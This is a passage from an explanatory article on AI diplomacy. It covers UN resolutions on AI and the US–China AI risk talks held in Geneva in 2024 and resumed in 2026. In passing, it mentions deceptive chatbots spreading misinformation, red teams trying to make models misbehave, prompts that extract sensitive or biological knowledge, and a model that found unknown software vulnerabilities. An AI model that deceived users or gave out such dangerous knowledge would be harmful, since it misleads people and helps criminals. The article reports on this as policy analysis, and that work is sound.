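Later research has not filled the gap. *Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact* (Palliyil, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 131 studies of AI tools that individuals choose to use. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average effect on the goals was about +1, though the score for peace and strong institutions was slightly negative because of misinformation and deceptive chatbots. But the studies had no information on impact for 221 of the 342 uses they described. The review does not cover systems that governments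 or companies deploy, and its literature search ended in March 2024, so it can't establish how newer AI affects development.

### How much can small computers do?

Center also told the reporters that developers would be able to do much of what they wanted, in both training and running AI, with "much, much less computing power than I think we initially imagined". But he acknowledged that the plans for frontier systems were "extraordinarily ambitious".

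He was largely right about using AI. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the system behind the first ChatGPT, had fallen more than 280-fold in about two years. In 2022, the smallest model to score above 60% on a standard test of general knowledge had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Two years later, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good phone, could do the same.

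By contrast, the same Stanford report found that the compute used to train notable models was doubling about every five months. The best-known case of cheap training is the open V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In December 2024 DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. That was very little by the standards of the big American laboratories, but DeepSeek still needed 2,048 advanced chips.

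A country without large data centres can therefore do a lot with AI if someone else trains a capable model and releases it or sells access. Center's advice works for a clinic or a farming app, but it gives a government little say over what the most powerful systems can do, which was the risk he had talked about in February.

### What a broad consensus is worth

The obvious objection to Center's approach is that almost 200 governments will agree only to something that requires very little of them. The resolution fits that objection, since a state could ignore nearly all of it without breaking any rule. China and the United States could both join it partly because neither had to change its laws. Two months after the resolution passed, the Council of Europe, a much smaller body of European states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI.

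The administration answered that the text was a start. Sullivan (2024) called it "a baseline set of principles to guide next steps" in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. Civil society groups also saw some value in it, saying in a joint statement published by ARTICLE 19 that people far from the UN benefit when states clarify how international law applies to new technologies.

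Some next steps followed in September 2024, when UN members agreed the Global Digital Compact and committed to setting up an independent scientific panel on AI, according to Mohammed, in *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting*. The compact also committed them to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and researchers can discuss risks. The resolution may have made this easier, but it did not start the talks on the compact, which were already under way in March. The panel and the dialogue produce reports and discussion, so two years on, the baseline had led to new institutions but few new duties.

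By then the United States had turned against them. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate," the American representative said, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said the Trump administration would work with "like-minded nations" instead, which is closer to the coalition the NSCAI had recommended than to Center's global conversation.

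The administration repeated the message through the year. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that in June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, promoted partnerships among free-market economies as the alternative to a global framework. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quoted Trump as telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation". Other reports quoted him as saying "robust" rather than "globalist", which would make the remark an objection to strict rules in general.

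Many other governments still want a UN role. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that in September Turkey's president called for a UN convention on AI, and that Pakistan supported slowing frontier development but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". But other governments no longer agree as easily as they did in 2024. On 25 November a General Assembly committee approved a draft that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on civilian AI, but only by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. The European objection is harder to interpret than the American one, because European governments had voted for the scientific panel in February. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57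 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that Russia had introduced the draft, so some of the 57 countries that opposed it may have been voting against Russia more than against the UN.

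## The US–China talks on AI risk in Geneva

While American diplomats were collecting co-sponsors at the UN, they were preparing for bilateral talks with China. Biden and President Xi Jinping had met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) lists this as one of the summit's three main agreements, along with restoring military contacts and curbing Chinese exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

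The AI meeting took six months to arrange. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that the two governments had discussed the agenda several times. In April 2024 Blinken and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing to go ahead. On 13 May, a day before the talks, the White House announced that Center and Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, would lead the American delegation.

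The announcement gave no reason for choosing Center and Chhabra, but they were obvious candidates. Center ran the State Department's office for AI diplomacy, and Chhabra had the closest equivalent job at the White House.

### What American officials ruled out

Before the meeting, officials told reporters anonymously that the talks would cover risk and safety, mainly of advanced systems, and would not produce a joint statement. They also ruled out joint research on frontier AI and any other technical collaboration. "Our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation," one of them said, according to Martina and Hunnicutt in *UPDATE 1-US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Those policies included the October 2022 export controls, which stopped American companies such as Nvidia from selling their best AI chips to China.

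That left an exchange of views, in which each side would explain what it meant by "risk" and "safety", what it was doing at home and how it thought the world should govern AI. Keaten (2024) reported in *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* that the Americans planned to describe their voluntary agreements with leading companies and their safety-testing requirements. They would also complain about China's use of AI in military and security work. They would not say whether they hoped for a joint pledge to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

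The officials gave two reasons for meeting. First, the United States had long discussed global safety with competitors, including the Soviet Union. Second, American ideas about safe AI would have more influence in other countries if those countries saw Washington "engaging seriously with the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The second reason resembles Center's argument that February for including China, but no report identifies him as one of the officials, so the words can't be attributed to him.

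Han quoted a note in which the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank, had predicted a month earlier that Beijing would instead prefer to discuss developing AI together. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Han that even without such cooperation, China could gain insight and influence from international discussions and present itself as a responsible power.

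### Two accounts of one meeting

The delegations met on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Center and Chhabra. The Americans came from the White House, including the NSC, and from the State and Commerce departments. The Chinese delegation drew on six bodies:

- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
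- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office

Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

The next day each side published a readout, a short official summary of the meeting. The White House released the American one. The Chinese one appeared on a foreign ministry social media account, and the newsletter Geopolitechs published it in the original and in translation.

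| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse of AI, with no examples | AI brings risks as well as opportunities, with no examples |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| Global governance | Keep building a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A widely accepted framework and standards, with the UN in the leading role |
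| Further contact | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Although the meeting was about risk, neither readout names a specific danger, such as a cyberattack or an engineered disease. Associated Press' *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* notes that the NSC's spokesperson did not explain what kind of misuse the Americans meant. The earlier briefing suggests military and security uses. China's complaint is easier to interpret, because Beijing had often attacked the controls on chip exports. The English version in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) has "suppression" instead of "pressure".

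The two texts make the governments' positions on global governance look closer than they were. Both governments wanted broad agreement and had just supported the UN resolution. But the Americans put most of their effort into the G7, which does not include China, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). China wanted a stronger UN role partly to keep American companies and the American government from dominating how the rules are written.

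The talks produced no joint statement or agreed measures, and neither readout included a date for another meeting. China-US Focus also reports that the Chinese delegation tried to get the technology restrictions reversed and proposed joint research projects. Neither readout mentions the research proposal. If the report is right, the delegation asked for two things that American officials had publicly refused the day before.

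Center does not seem to have commented publicly on the talks in 2024. The closest comment from his office's chain of command came from Fick, who said on 6 June that the United States wanted to continue the talks. Fick suggested that the two governments could exchange information about how they align frontier AI with human values. National Public Radio's introduction to its September 2026 interview with Center does not include his assessment of the Geneva talks.

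### Was it a success?

Most analysts at the time judged the meeting by whether it would lead to further talks. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, said the "real verdict" would be whether the two governments kept talking, in a remark reprinted in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*. Manoj Harjani took a similar view in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), written for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He thought it was a good sign that the two sides had met at all, given how bad relations had been. He also warned that if Donald Trump won the election that November, his administration might suspend the talks.

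Michelle Giuda, a former State Department official, rejected that standard. "It's not about the meeting," she said in the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024). She defined success as the United States and its allies innovating faster than China and setting the rules. But being ahead of China does not prevent a Chinese system from causing an accident or a criminal from misusing one, which were the risks the talks were supposed to address.

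By Toner's test, the Geneva talks failed for more than two years. There is no sign of a second round under Biden, and Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, said that the administration had tried "once". In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the attempt "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two sides had arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. That is harsh, given that they had discussed the agenda several times before the meeting. Each side may instead have known what the other wanted to discuss and hoped to talk about something else.

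Singer (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also call the meeting a "mismatch" in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, and say it drifted into politics and trade as a result.

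The delegation lists support this only in part. China sent officials from its science and industry ministries and its internet regulator, and one of the two American leaders was a historian. But Yang's department manages relations with the United States, not technology, so he was likely to treat AI as one dispute among several. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the readouts or with the absence of both defence ministries.

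### Human control of nuclear weapons

Harjani proposed that the next talks focus on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States had committed to this in 2022, and earlier in May 2024 a State Department official had urged China to do the same. Harjani considered this urgent because China's arsenal had grown from an estimated 350 warheads in 2021 to about 500. In the Associated Press article *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI at the Center for a New American Security, called strict human control "a low bar to clear".

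The proposal is a sensible place to start, because neither government would have to give up a weapon or reveal how its AI works. Zhao told Han that Chinese policy experts already supported the principle, but the topic was "politically unappealing" to the leadership. The proposal's weakness is that it leaves out almost everything else the Americans wanted to discuss, including the civilian systems private companies were building.

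In November 2024, six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi both endorsed keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement, and they believe the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce the shared position. Neither government made its policy depend on the other's.

Little evidence connects the statement to Geneva. Neither readout from May mentions nuclear weapons, and the State Department was already pressing China on the subject through other channels. The talks may have helped by giving officials a first chance to discuss AI risk face to face, but the fact that the statement came later does not show that they did. It is also unknown whether Center had any part in the statement.

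### Talks resume under Trump

Official contact on AI resumed in 2026, after Center had left government. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the resumption to 7 April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. Both governments now had to consider what criminals or terrorists might do with such a system.

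Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would work out a protocol to keep the most capable models away from "nonstate actors", and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Former American officials defended the idea on grounds of self-interest, arguing that talks would give Washington a view of China's progress and weak points (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Zhao had attributed a similar motive to China two years earlier.

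On 20 September, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led about eight hours of talks in New York on trade and AI. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Trump and Xi approved a channel for these notifications at their Washington summit later that week, and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

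The two governments again published different versions. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, called it AI throughout. Both governments described the meeting planned for November as the "next" one, which suggests that they counted the New York talks as the first.

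Bessent said on 10 November that a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The two positions are compatible because governments can share test methods without accepting common rules.

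It is unclear whether the November round took place. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still carried a caption describing the round as scheduled for that month. Abiri wanted the two governments' next discussion to cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

### What a useful channel needs

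Some of the most detailed advice comes from people who take part in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings between experts and former officials. Hass and R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology belong to one that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run for seven years. Hass's main lesson from 2024 is that diplomats must agree on the agenda and aims before talks begin. He also expects long periods without visible progress, because his own dialogue has had them.

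Edelman said that the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue depends on "mutual interest", not trust. Both governments fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, so he sees these threats as natural subjects for discussion. Unofficial talks can help prepare these subjects, because experts can test ideas that either government can disown.

Singer, who also convenes such dialogues, would start with how to test models for extreme risks. In his view, the two sides could compare how they organise red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave, but should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or specialised biological knowledge. He wants AI companies to advise the American side, since they know the systems best. He also thinks China is more ready for this conversation than it was in 2024, because the Shanghai AI Lab has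 since run tests for extreme risks and got results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his company's.

Singer agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that Washington should not trade chips for Chinese promises on safety. The American argument for keeping the two apart is strong, because a safety measure that depends on a trade deal can collapse with it. But keeping them apart would require China to set aside the complaint it cared about most in Geneva, which remains unresolved. Fudan University researchers in Shanghai wrote that the American export rules of January 2026, which allow some chip sales if the chips pass through the United States for testing, had increased Chinese fears of tampering. The new dialogue also does little to separate safety from trade, since the officials who negotiate tariffs also negotiated its terms.

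Commentators agree less on how much to attempt. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested that the two governments could define red lines on issues such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious before the two sides have built some trust. They would begin with regular exchanges between technical specialists, led by officials senior enough to act on them.

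The incident channel goes further than anything agreed in Geneva, but its value depends on details that neither government has published. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In 2024, China-US Focus had doubted that an AI hotline would be useful, because earlier crisis lines between Washington and Beijing had worked badly.
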